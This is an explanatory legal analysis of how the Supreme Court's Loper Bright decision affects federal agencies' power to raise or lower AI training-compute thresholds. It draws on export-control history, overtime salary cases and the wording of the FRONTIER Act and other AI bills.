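# How the Loper Bright decision affects AI thresholds that agencies can update

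## Why AI thresholds need updating and what Loper Bright changed

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which its developer takes on legal duties, such as notifying the government or reporting safety tests. The usual American figure is 10^26 operations, and several federal proposals would let an agency change it later, because AI develops faster than Congress legislates. The reach of such powers became less certain on June 28, 2024, when the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 precedent that had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Agencies can still set and change thresholds, but their power to do so now depends far more on whether Congress expressly granted it.

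### What the number counts

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numeric values that determine its output, by running the model over large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip made for this kind of work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take roughly 10,000 A100s running for a year.

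The figure entered federal policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers of models above that threshold to report to the government and directed the Secretary of Commerce to update the threshold regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25.

Legislators have practical reasons to base thresholds on training compute. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. A developer can calculate compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts, when there is still time to attach conditions. An outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms. Tests of a model's capabilities measure risk more directly, but nobody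 can run them before the model exists, and developers can game them. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, then use tests of the model to decide which precautions its developer must take. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out the weakness of this measure: compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

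### Why the number goes out of date

Better algorithms lower the appropriate compute threshold. Researchers keep finding model designs and training methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a training run below 10^26 operations can produce a model as dangerous as one that used to need that many. Work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, lowers the appropriate threshold further. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

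Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold. It lets more developers afford a training run of 10^26 operations without making such a run more dangerous, so the law eventually covers startups and universities whose models raise little concern. Regulators may also learn that models just above the threshold are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself, and either would justify raising it. But raising it merely because too many firms have crossed it means accepting more risk to save on paperwork and oversight. Algorithmic progress makes the choice harder because it lets small developers build models with dangerous capabilities, and a lower threshold would burden those same developers.

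When Heim and Koessler wrote, training compute for notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would pass a threshold set at ten times the compute of their largest models in about twenty months.

Two drafts of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, guarded against opposite errors, covering too few models and covering too many. The May 2024 draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. It would therefore have included newer models that reached the same performance with less compute. The final draft dropped the performance test and covered a model above the compute threshold only if its training also cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded models that were cheaper to train.

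### The supercomputer limits

The United States has had to raise a computing threshold before. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the limit rose to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 it varied with the buyer's country. For the group that included China and Russia, it was 28,000 in August 2000 and 190,000 in 2002, nearly a thousand times the original figure. The 190,000 limit matched the rating of a popular server with 32 processors. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times what had counted as a supercomputer in 1992.

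Raising the limit did not keep MTOPS useful as a measure. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that buyers could link uncontrolled machines into clusters reaching about 70,000 MTOPS, well over the 28,000 limit at the time. Government and industry experts told the auditors that MTOPS had become an "outdated and invalid" basis for licensing.

Congress had meanwhile set its own threshold in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to give notice before shipping computers above 2,000 MTOPS to countries of concern. The President could raise that figure, but only after sending Congress a report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security, and then waiting six months, which Congress later cut to 60 days. Some AI proposals would similarly set a threshold in statute and let the executive change it under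 certain conditions. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favored ending the computer controls altogether, but he kept them because the act required it.

The power to raise the threshold did not clearly include the power to change its unit. The government wanted to replace MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which count trillions of high-precision operations per second and give more weight to specialized "vector" machines. McLoughlin and Fergusson warned that this might need Congress's approval because the act referred to MTOPS. The administration treated the switch as an adjustment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), adopted the new measure that April, after the President had sent Congress a report. In June, after the new limit had taken effect, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer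 Control Threshold* (2006) concluded that the report had not fully addressed any of the points the act required.

### Who can change a definition

A threshold can usually be updated faster if it is written in a regulation rather than a statute. Only the legislature can amend a statutory definition. An agency can revise a regulatory definition, using power that a statute gives it, through notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers them and publishes a final rule. That takes anywhere from several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations*, and White House review of economically significant rules adds more months.

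Many regulatory schemes combine a general definition from Congress with a detailed one from the agency. The agency's definition can clarify the statute but cannot override it. If Congress writes a threshold of 10^26 into an act and says nothing more, no agency can change it to 10^27. *Loper Bright* changed the harder cases, where the statute leaves something open and the agency claims the right to settle it.

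### From Chevron to the best reading

Under *Chevron*, a court reviewing an agency's reading of a statute first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the court enforced Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even one the judges would not have chosen. Courts presumed that when Congress left an ambiguity in a statute that an agency administers, it meant the agency to resolve it. An agency could also change its reading and still get deference.

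Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, rejected this under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. Section 706 requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law." It prescribes deferential review for an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but not for its legal interpretations. The majority reasoned that ambiguity is often accidental and gives little indication of who should resolve it. Judges must use the ordinary tools of interpretation to find the best reading, and a "permissible" one is no longer enough.

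A court may still find an agency's interpretation of a statute persuasive, but need not follow it. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 decision that the *Loper Bright* majority endorsed, the interpretation's weight depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. An interpretation is especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after the statute was enacted and has kept it ever since. *Skidmore* therefore helps an agency much less than *Chevron* did when it tries to update an old definition by reinterpreting it, because each change makes the agency's interpretation less persuasive.

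### The statutes that still give discretion

The most useful part of the opinion for AI thresholds is a short passage in which the Supreme Court observed that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency a degree of discretion (603 U.S. at 394–95). The Court named three ways Congress does this.

Congress can expressly delegate to an agency the power to define a particular term. Footnote 5 of Loper Bright cites two examples. One is a labor law that exempts certain workers who provide companionship to people unable to care for themselves, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations ..." The other requires nuclear operators to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard," and lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define that phrase. A bill covering "frontier models, as defined by regulations of the Secretary of Commerce" would closely follow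 this pattern.

Congress can also empower an agency to make rules that "fill up the details" of a statute, a phrase from an 1825 case, or to regulate within the limits of a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." Footnote 6 of the decision cites a clean-water provision that depends on the "judgment" of the head of the Environmental Protection Agency and a clean-air provision that directs the agency to regulate power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary." An instruction to set an "appropriate" compute threshold would resemble the clean-air provision.

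Some AI bills would let an agency replace a figure that Congress wrote. None of the four statutes cited in the Loper Bright footnotes grants that power, but the Court offered them only as examples, and nothing in its reasoning limits express delegation to words rather than numbers.

Once a court finds that a statute delegates discretion to an agency, it must recognize the delegation if the Constitution permits it, fix its boundaries, and make sure the agency engaged in "reasoned decisionmaking" within them. If an agency raised a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, a judge would decide independently whether the statute let the agency change the number at all, and whether it could raise the number or only lower it. The judge would review the choice of 10^27 more deferentially, requiring reasons that fit the agency's evidence but not picking a better number. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper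 Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) confirms that this deferential review of delegated policy choices survives. It also suggests that courts may now find delegations more readily, which would reduce the decision's impact on agencies.

### One rule under both regimes

A dispute about electric motors shows the difference. In 1992 Congress told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" and wrote the definition itself. It covered certain "NEMA general purpose" motors built in a two-digit frame series in accordance with a 1987 publication of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA). Frame numbers describe physical size, and the definition gave no horsepower figure. In 2010 the department issued standards for motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. NEMA sued, arguing that tables in its publication capped small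 motors at 1 horsepower, and slower designs at 0.75 or 0.5.

In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the Fourth Circuit upheld the rule 2–1. At *Chevron*'s first step, it found that the definition did not unambiguously contain NEMA's cap. It reasoned that the reference to the publication, which followed a comma, most naturally modified frame size alone, and that Congress had given an explicit horsepower range elsewhere in the act when it wanted one. At the second step, the majority found the department's reading reasonable because manufacturers' own catalogs advertised motors of up to 3 horsepower as general purpose, but it expressly declined to call that reading the only permissible one. Judge Shedd dissented, finding that the statute clearly supported NEMA's reading and citing a House committee report that referred to motors "of less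 than one horsepower."

After *Loper Bright*, a court can no longer uphold the department's interpretation just because it is reasonable. Writing shortly before the ruling, Bullock (2024) said in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* that the new question would be whether the best interpretation of the statute lets the department regulate motors of 1 to 3 horsepower, and expected suits like NEMA's to succeed more often. The department could still claim an implied delegation, arguing that the power to set standards for small motors includes the power to define them. If that failed, it would have to win on the text, helped only by whatever weight the court gave its interpretation under *Skidmore*. The department's own record would weaken its textual argument, because a 2007 department document had described the publication's small motors as running up to 1 horsepower,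 and the department had told commenters that the publication governed "all facets" of the definition.

The department's reading might still win, because the Fourth Circuit majority said that the more reliable signs of meaning "strongly support" it, which is more than *Chevron* required. The end of *Chevron* also does not reopen the 2011 judgment by itself, since the Supreme Court said that reliance on the old doctrine is not enough reason to overturn past holdings.

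The greater loss is agencies' flexibility to update a law's coverage without going back to Congress. The Fourth Circuit preserved that flexibility by deliberately leaving open whether the 1987 edition controlled the whole definition, so that the department could later adopt a broader reading and regulate enclosed motors, which only later editions count as general purpose. Loper Bright requires courts to find the single best reading of a statute, which gives them little reason to leave such a question open.

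Bullock's solution is for Congress to grant the discretion expressly. If Congress had authorized the department to define "small electric motor" according to its own policy judgment, the court would ask only whether 3 horsepower fell within that grant. *Legal Considerations* applies the same lesson to AI with a hypothetical federal statute modeled on California's May 2024 draft. The statute would cover models that match what 10^26 operations could produce in 2024, but it would not name an agency to calculate the equivalent figure each year. An agency that published a figure anyway could rely only on an implied delegation. Even an express power to update the compute figure might not let the agency switch to another measure when compute is no longer a good guide to capability. Export control officials faced this problem when MTOPS stopped being a useful measure.

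## When a court will accept an agency's power to set or move a number

Writers on AI law disagree about how much Congress can still leave to agencies. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, predicted that courts would "play a commanding role" in deciding what rules constrain the development of AI. Garcia's introduction to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), an Aspen Digital handbook for legislative drafters, goes further. It urges policymakers to get definitions right in the text of a bill because they "can no longer confer this responsibility" on agencies. *Legal Considerations* argues that Kagan probably overstated the decision's effect on AI, and that an agency can still define a term when Congress has explicitly told it to. Bullock's article reached the same conclusion about explicit grants of authority.

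The opinion supports Bullock and the institute on this point, because the majority named statutes that let agencies define terms as one way Congress grants discretion. Garcia's warning is right about cases where the statute is silent, because Congress now has to grant the power expressly, or at least through a structure from which a judge will infer it.

Kagan acknowledged that the majority told courts to honor statutes letting an agency "define" or "delimit" a term. She objected that judges would have to look for such grants one statute at a time. Justice Scalia had supported *Chevron* partly because it replaced that statute-by-statute search, which he called "a font of uncertainty and litigation." Kagan's prediction about AI is most convincing for terms that Congress leaves open. She asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" and when one population of squirrels is "distinct"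 from another. She thought government scientists were better placed than judges to answer. The majority replied that Congress expects courts to handle technical questions, with the agency's expertise to inform them. A law that regulated "frontier models" without defining the term or empowering anyone else to define it would raise the same kind of question.

The Loper Bright majority was least willing to defer to an agency's interpretation of the scope of its own power. Whether an agency may move a threshold is a question about that scope, so the result depends heavily on the wording of the statute.

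### A number with no power to change it

Even under *Chevron*, an agency could not change a number that Congress had fixed in a statute, as the Supreme Court held in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). The Clean Air Act required permits for facilities that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the permit and the type of facility. Carbon dioxide is emitted in far larger quantities than the pollutants Congress had in mind, so those thresholds would have covered huge numbers of small sources. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore used 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases. The Court held that the agency could not rewrite clear statutory numbers just because they worked badly. It also held that greenhouse gases alone could not trigger the permit requirements.

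An AI statute that set a threshold of 10^26 operations, without giving the agency power to change it, would bind the agency in the same way, however outdated the figure became. The agency might still have to decide how to count operations, such as whether to add those used in fine-tuning to those used in the original training run. A court would now decide for itself which counting rule best fits the text, unless Congress had given the agency that choice.

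### A standard with no power to set the number

*Legal Considerations* describes a harder case, a hypothetical federal statute modeled on the May 2024 draft of SB 1047. The statute would test whether a model has "similar or greater performance" to one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, but it names no agency to publish the equivalent compute figure. The SB 1047 draft would have judged performance by the benchmarks, or standard tests, commonly used for leading models.

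Suppose an agency announced that 3 × 10^25 operations now gave the same performance, and a developer just above that figure sued. The agency would argue that Congress implicitly gave it the power to publish an equivalent figure, because Congress could not have expected every developer to work one out alone. The institute expects such arguments to fail more often than they would have under *Chevron*, depending on the statute's language, the kind of definition the agency issued and the judge's philosophy. It also expects agencies to regulate more cautiously to avoid lawsuits, which would not show up in a count of court rulings.

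The agency would probably do better if it could present the dispute as one of fact. The judge decides how much "similar" performance the statute requires. But the Administrative Procedure Act still prescribes deferential review of factual findings, such as how well a particular model performs on the benchmarks. Two Supreme Court cases from the 1940s fall between these categories. In *Gray v. Powell*, the Court accepted an agency's decision that a railroad was not a coal "producer," and in *NLRB v. Hearst*, it accepted a labor board's decision that newsboys were "employees." The *Loper Bright* majority said this deference was limited to "factbound determinations" and was inconsistent even there. Kagan said she would be glad if courts could still defer whenever law and fact are entwined, but she doubted that the majority meant to allow it.

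By that logic, a court would be more likely to uphold an agency's finding, based on test results, that one named model met the 2024 standard than to uphold a figure that bound every developer. But case-by-case findings would lose much of what makes a compute threshold attractive, because the tests only work on a model that already exists.

### An express power to define

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 exempts from overtime pay anyone employed in a "bona fide executive, administrative, or professional capacity," and lets the Labor Department define and delimit those terms by regulation. The companionship exemption, which the Supreme Court cited as a model of express delegation, is in the same section of the act and uses the same two verbs. The act sets no salary figure for the white-collar exemption, but since 1938 the department has denied it to workers who earn less than a set minimum,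 whatever their duties.

In 2019 the department raised that minimum from $455 to $684 a week. Robert Mayfield, who ran thirteen fast-food restaurants in Austin, Texas, sued, arguing that the power to define these jobs covered only duties, so the department could not use salary at all. He did not separately argue that $684 was too high or that the department could not raise an existing minimum.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected this argument in September 2024 in *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor*. Judge Elrod wrote that because the statute explicitly delegated the power to "define" and "delimit" terms such as "executive", the question was whether the rule fell within the outer boundaries of that power. To define a word is to explain what it means, and a definition can combine several characteristics, as "bachelor" combines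 sex and marital status. To delimit is to mark a boundary. A salary minimum could do either. The word "executive" also suggests a certain status, for which pay is a reasonable proxy, and the act as a whole protects low-paid workers.

Mayfield pointed out that Congress had written salary tests into other exemptions, including one for baseball players, but not into this one. The Fourth Circuit had relied on a similar argument in the electric motor case. Elrod found Mayfield's argument irrelevant because the court was deciding only whether the power to define the word "executive" let the department add a salary requirement, not whether the word already contained one. An agency with an express delegation can therefore survive an argument that might defeat it if it were only interpreting a statute.

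The ruling also helps an agency that needs to change its figure often. The panel said it did not need *Skidmore* and questioned whether the doctrine still has a role, since a court must adopt the best reading of a statute and reject any other, whatever weight the agency's view might get. But it added that any *Skidmore* weight would favor the department, which had claimed the same power for over eighty years even though the dollar amount had varied. Under that approach, changing the number does not count as changing the agency's interpretation of the law.

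### When a proxy replaces the statute

The power to define and delimit has limits. Elrod warned that a characteristic "would raise serious questions" if it had no rational relationship to the statute's text and structure, or if it differed so much in scope that it effectively replaced the original. If a proxy "frequently yields different results" from the characteristic Congress chose, the agency is replacing the statutory terms. The court accepted salary as a proxy because pay and duties were strongly linked.

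Two months later, a federal trial judge in Texas relied on that warning to strike down the department's next increase. The 2024 rule had three stages, which are compared here with the 2019 rule.

| Change | Minimum weekly salary | Workers losing the exemption (department estimate) | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 rule | $455 to $684 | 1.2 million | Upheld; level not challenged |
| July 2024 | $684 to $844 | about 1 million | Struck down |
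| January 2025 | $844 to $1,128 | about 3 million more | Struck down |
| From July 2027 | automatic update every three years | millions more over time | Struck down |

In *State of Texas v. United States Department of Labor* (2024), Judge Sean Jordan of the Eastern District of Texas began with dictionaries from the 1930s, which defined "executive," "administrative," "professional" and "capacity" in terms of what a person does. In his view, a salary minimum was lawful if almost all the workers it excluded would also have failed the duties test. The department's data showed that the new minimums also excluded many workers who would have passed. Of the 12.7 million salaried white-collar workers earning less than $1,128 a week, 4.8 million, or 38 percent, had duties that qualified for the exemption. Among those earning between $942 and $1,128, the share was about 51 percent.

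Jordan also struck down the July 2024 increase, although the department had reached $844 by applying its earlier formula to newer earnings data. As in 2004 and 2019, it had set the minimum at the 20th percentile of salaried workers' pay in the South and in retail. Jordan estimated that at least a third of the workers whose pay was between the old and new minimums did exempt work. He also noted that only five years had passed since the last increase and that the federal minimum wage had not changed. At least in his court, then, an agency can exceed its power even if it keeps its method and only updates the data.

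Jordan's arithmetic is questionable because he compared these shares with a guideline that measured something different. Under that guideline, which the department adopted in 1958, the salary minimum should disqualify no more than about 10 percent of exempt workers in the lowest-paying regions, industries, towns and firms. The 10 percent is a share of workers with exempt duties, whereas Jordan's 38 percent is a share of workers who earned too little. On the department's figures, about 30 million salaried white-collar workers had qualifying duties, so a $1,128 minimum would have excluded about 16 percent of them nationwide. The share was presumably higher in the lowest-paying categories, so the rule may still have exceeded the guideline, but by less than his comparison suggests.

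### What this implies for compute

Neither salary case involved AI, so applying them to compute thresholds is an inference. Suppose Congress regulated models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security," the language of Executive Order 14110, and told the Commerce Department to define that category. *Legal Considerations* expects such an express grant of power to remain valid after *Loper Bright*, and *Mayfield* supports this view. But if the department defined the category as every model above 10^26 operations, a developer could argue that the department had replaced the statute's risk test with a compute test.

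The department's answer would start with scaling laws, which link compute to capability much as *Mayfield* linked pay to rank. The link between capability and security risk is looser, and better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability every year. Regular updates would help the department's case, because a threshold that tracks current evidence gives fewer wrong results than one left unchanged for a decade.

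The outcome would depend largely on how a court counted those wrong results. A developer would probably use Jordan's method and ask what share of the models above the threshold are harmless. That share could be large for a precautionary threshold, which is set to catch models before anyone knows what they can do. The department would prefer to ask what share of all harmless models the threshold catches, which would be tiny because almost every model uses far less compute. The *Mayfield* court did not say which comparison matters, or how many errors are too many.

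Congress could avoid most of this objection through the wording of the delegation. The executive order told Commerce to define and regularly update "the set of technical conditions" that would make a model subject to its reporting requirements. In a statute, those words would directly authorize technical measures, and a compute figure would easily qualify. The objection would be even weaker if Congress made compute the test and let the agency adjust the amount, because the agency would then be using the characteristic Congress chose.

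### Automatic updates

A formula that raises or lowers a threshold on a schedule would spare an agency repeated rulemaking. The Labor Department wanted one for that reason, having once gone from 1975 to 2004 without revising its salary minimum. Its 2024 rule would have updated the minimum every three years using new earnings data, without further notice and comment.

Jordan held that indexing was not allowed under the statute, which told the department to define and delimit the exemption "from time to time by regulations," subject to the Administrative Procedure Act. He read those words to require a new rulemaking, with evidence and public comment, for each change. The department had put the formula through notice and comment, but he did not accept that as a substitute for comment on each later increase. He added that the formula tracked pay rather than changes in duties, that Congress had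 expressly authorized indexing in other statutes, and that the department had said in 2004 that it had no power to index. The department argued that nothing in the act prohibited indexing, but Jordan answered that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it.

If an AI statute used the same "from time to time by regulations" language, a threshold that fell each year with estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency would be open to the same objection. But Jordan's reasoning rests on the words of one statute, so Congress could still authorize a formula.

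The judgment set the rule aside for employers nationwide, according to the law firm Bracewell (2024). The department appealed, and the Fifth Circuit (2025) paused the case that April while the agency reconsidered the rule. The department later dropped the appeal, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tosses Another DOL Overtime Rule Appeal*, and Bracewell (2026) reports that it has rescinded the rule. The department also dropped its appeal from a second Texas ruling against the same rule, in a suit by the software company Flint Avenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Drops Defense of Biden-Era Overtime Expansion* (2026). The Fifth Circuit therefore never decided whether Jordan had applied *Mayfield* correctly. His opinion does not bind other judges, but future challengers can use its detailed argument.

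### The record since Loper Bright

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) surveys the decision's first six months, when courts cited it more than 400 times. It covers all the citing decisions by state courts (28), the Supreme Court (10) and the federal appeals courts (111), along with 121 federal trial court decisions that discussed Loper Bright seriously. The lower federal courts invalidated new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time, but they upheld other agency actions, such as orders in individual cases, more than 60 percent of the time.

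An agency that revised a threshold through notice and comment would be issuing a new rule, the kind of action that fared worst, but the 84 percent figure is a poor guide to its chances. Craig cautions that many of those rules would have been vulnerable under the old law too, and the figure combines rules issued under express powers with rules that relied on an agency's interpretation of vague text. *Mayfield* and the Texas case, which both fall within the six months, involved the same express delegation, and the department won one and lost the other.

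The Supreme Court again distinguished interpretation from discretion in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over the environmental review of a planned railroad in Utah. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts interpret statutes without deferring to the agency, but generally review deferentially when an agency exercises discretion that a statute grants. The Court treated the level of detail an environmental report needs as a matter of discretion, because deciding it requires factual and predictive judgment. Choosing a compute threshold under an express statutory power would require similar judgment.

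## How US AI bills word the power to update

Congress can let an agency change a threshold, or it can ask the agency for advice and make the change itself. Recent proposals do both. The House *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July as H.R. 9925, would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds in the statute but not lower them. Its predecessor, a June House discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, left every change to Congress. Two Senate bills, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, also left the final decision to Congress. The AI Incident Reporting Act, proposed in 2026, contains no numerical thresholds and would have the agency set them from the start. California's SB 53, which is already in force, calls for an annual reassessment.

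| Measure | Who changes the threshold | Direction | Risk in court after *Loper Bright* | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce official, by regulation | Up only | Low for an increase; a decrease would be unlawful | Referred to House committees, July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Congress, on yearly advice from Commerce | Either | Very low | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
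| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Congress, on advice from Commerce every two years | Either | Very low | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department proposes, Congress approves | Either | Very low once approved | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Agency | Either, unless the text limits it | Moderate; depends on the wording of the grant | Proposed in 2026 |
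| California SB 53 | State legislature, on yearly advice from a state department | Either | *Loper Bright* does not apply | In force |

None of the federal proposals had become law by December 2026. H.R. 9925 has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees on July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that is not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

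### The FRONTIER Act's power to increase

The bill places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report on each such model and notify the government of serious safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, register with the government and hire an outside auditor. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also have a government-licensed organization assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

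Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds through notice and comment. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that he or she determines is "best calculated" to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to leave out the others. This decision must take into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, changes in the cost of training, inflation and the effect on regulated companies. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds and publish a reasoned decision on whether an increase is warranted. An increase takes effect no earlier than 180 days after final publication and applies only to obligations that arise from then on.

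When used to raise the thresholds, this power is about as secure as a delegation can be after *Loper Bright*. The statute grants it expressly and specifies the numbers it applies to. The statute also already uses compute as its test, which largely answers the proxy objection from *Mayfield*. The word "determines" assigns the judgment to the Under Secretary, similar to the clean-water provision cited in *Loper Bright*.

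The grant would let the Under Secretary change only amounts, not replace compute with another measure, as export officials needed to do with MTOPS. The bill also lacks the usual general power to issue whatever rules are needed to carry it out. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow," and the list of subjects in section 3 does not include how to count operations. The definition of a frontier model includes operations used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning. If a developer used another model to generate its training data, a judge would decide whether the operations used to generate that data count, and would owe the Under Secretary's answer no deference.

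The text the sponsors released also contains a drafting error. Section 3(f) refers to the compute threshold in "subsection (l)" of section 2, but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). The intended meaning is clear because *l* is the twelfth letter and paragraph 12 defines "frontier model." The references to (o) and (v) match paragraphs 15 and 22 in the same way. A court would very probably read the letters as numbers, but a lawyer challenging a new threshold would surely raise the point. Congress could easily correct the error.

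### Raising the threshold to 10^27

Suppose the bill passes and, in January 2028, the Under Secretary proposes to raise the compute threshold to 10^27 because tests suggest that models below that level are not dangerous enough to regulate.

The statute very likely allows a tenfold increase, since section 3(f) sets no cap. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a power to "modify" a requirement allowed only moderate changes, but the word "increase" has no such limit. The criteria would still rule out a threshold so high that it exempted models the Under Secretary knew to be dangerous.

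Courts would review the choice of 10^27 itself deferentially, but the Under Secretary would still need evidence about models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, and would have to explain how better algorithms affect the risk. The bill requires only the level "best calculated" to cover every dangerous model and exclude every harmless one. Because no number could do both, this wording leaves the Under Secretary to decide how to trade one kind of error against the other.

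The criteria are circular in a way that a challenger might use. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk from a frontier model, and a frontier model is one above the compute threshold. Under a literal reading, any increase in the threshold would therefore satisfy the test, because a model that dropped below the new threshold could no longer present "catastrophic risk". A court would probably avoid this by asking whether the models about to lose coverage present such a risk under the existing threshold.

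If an agency raised the threshold, it is not obvious who would sue. Developers released from the bill's duties would have no reason to. A safety group might object, but federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury of their own, and the Supreme Court has long made this harder to show for plaintiffs who complain that the government regulates someone else too little. Courts might therefore never review the increase, even if it were poorly reasoned.

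Developers just above 10^26 would have more reason to sue if the Under Secretary refused to raise the threshold. They could probably get a court to order an overdue two-year review, because the bill requires one. An order to raise the threshold would be much harder to get, because under the bill the Under Secretary "may" raise it. The developers would answer that the Under Secretary "shall" set each threshold at the best level, and the text leaves some room for that argument.

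The procedure is also slow compared with AI development. If the rule took a year to finish and the 180-day delay followed, the new threshold would apply from about July 2029. At the fourfold annual growth in training compute that Heim and Koessler reported, the largest training runs would by then have grown about eightfold since the proposal. Developers in the affected range would remain covered during the wait, so the delay favors caution. They would also remain liable for any violations committed before the new threshold took effect.

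### A dangerous model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold, and tests show that it gives substantial help in making a biological weapon. This is plausible because, with the five- to twentyfold gain that Heim and Koessler cite for work done after training, the model could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 operations without such work. Under the bill, however, only the operations used count toward the threshold, regardless of how well the model performs.

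The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to reach this model, because "increase" has only one meaning here and the two-year review likewise covers only whether an increase is warranted. *Loper Bright* does not change this result, which the Supreme Court's 2014 Clean Air Act ruling would already have required.

Reinterpreting the count might get around the problem. If the developer had built its model by fine-tuning a larger one, the definition could well include the operations used to train the original. But the definition does not mention adding the larger model's operations when a developer trains a new model on the larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Section 8 of the bill, on emergency orders, expressly mentions models trained on another model's outputs. A judge looking for the best reading would probably infer that Congress knew how to include distilled models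 and chose not to in the definition.

Those emergency orders would not help much either. They let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," but only if it is a frontier model. An order against a frontier model can extend to smaller models derived from it, including those distilled after the order, but it binds only the developer it names, that developer's affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It could not bind an unconnected company with a model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that already had a larger, covered model would not have to report a model of that size, because the reporting duties apply to frontier models.

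States might not be able to fill the gap. Section 9 would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers of any size in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The first two bars depend on the term "catastrophic risk," which the bill defines only for frontier models, so a state could argue that it may still regulate smaller ones. The incident-reporting provision has no such limit and covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," so a state probably could not require the developer to report that someone had stolen the model.

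The same argument applies if the threshold rises to 10^27. The developer of a model trained on 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer have federal duties for it, but the model would also no longer be a frontier model for the purpose of section 9. States might then be free to impose their own transparency and audit rules on it. A developer that lobbied for the higher threshold could therefore face several state laws instead of one federal law.

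### Criteria that point down and a power that goes up

Section 3(f) lists algorithmic efficiency among the considerations for a power that can only raise the compute threshold, although better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The two provisions can be reconciled if algorithmic progress is treated as a reason to refuse an increase or to make a smaller one, such as choosing 3 × 10^26 when cheaper hardware alone would have justified 10^27. A court would probably read the bill this way, because this reading gives effect to every word.

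The Under Secretary still could not follow the criteria if they called for a threshold below 10^26, because the bill requires the "best calculated" level but gives no power to set one that low. At best, the Under Secretary could leave the threshold alone and perhaps use the published review to tell Congress that it is too high.

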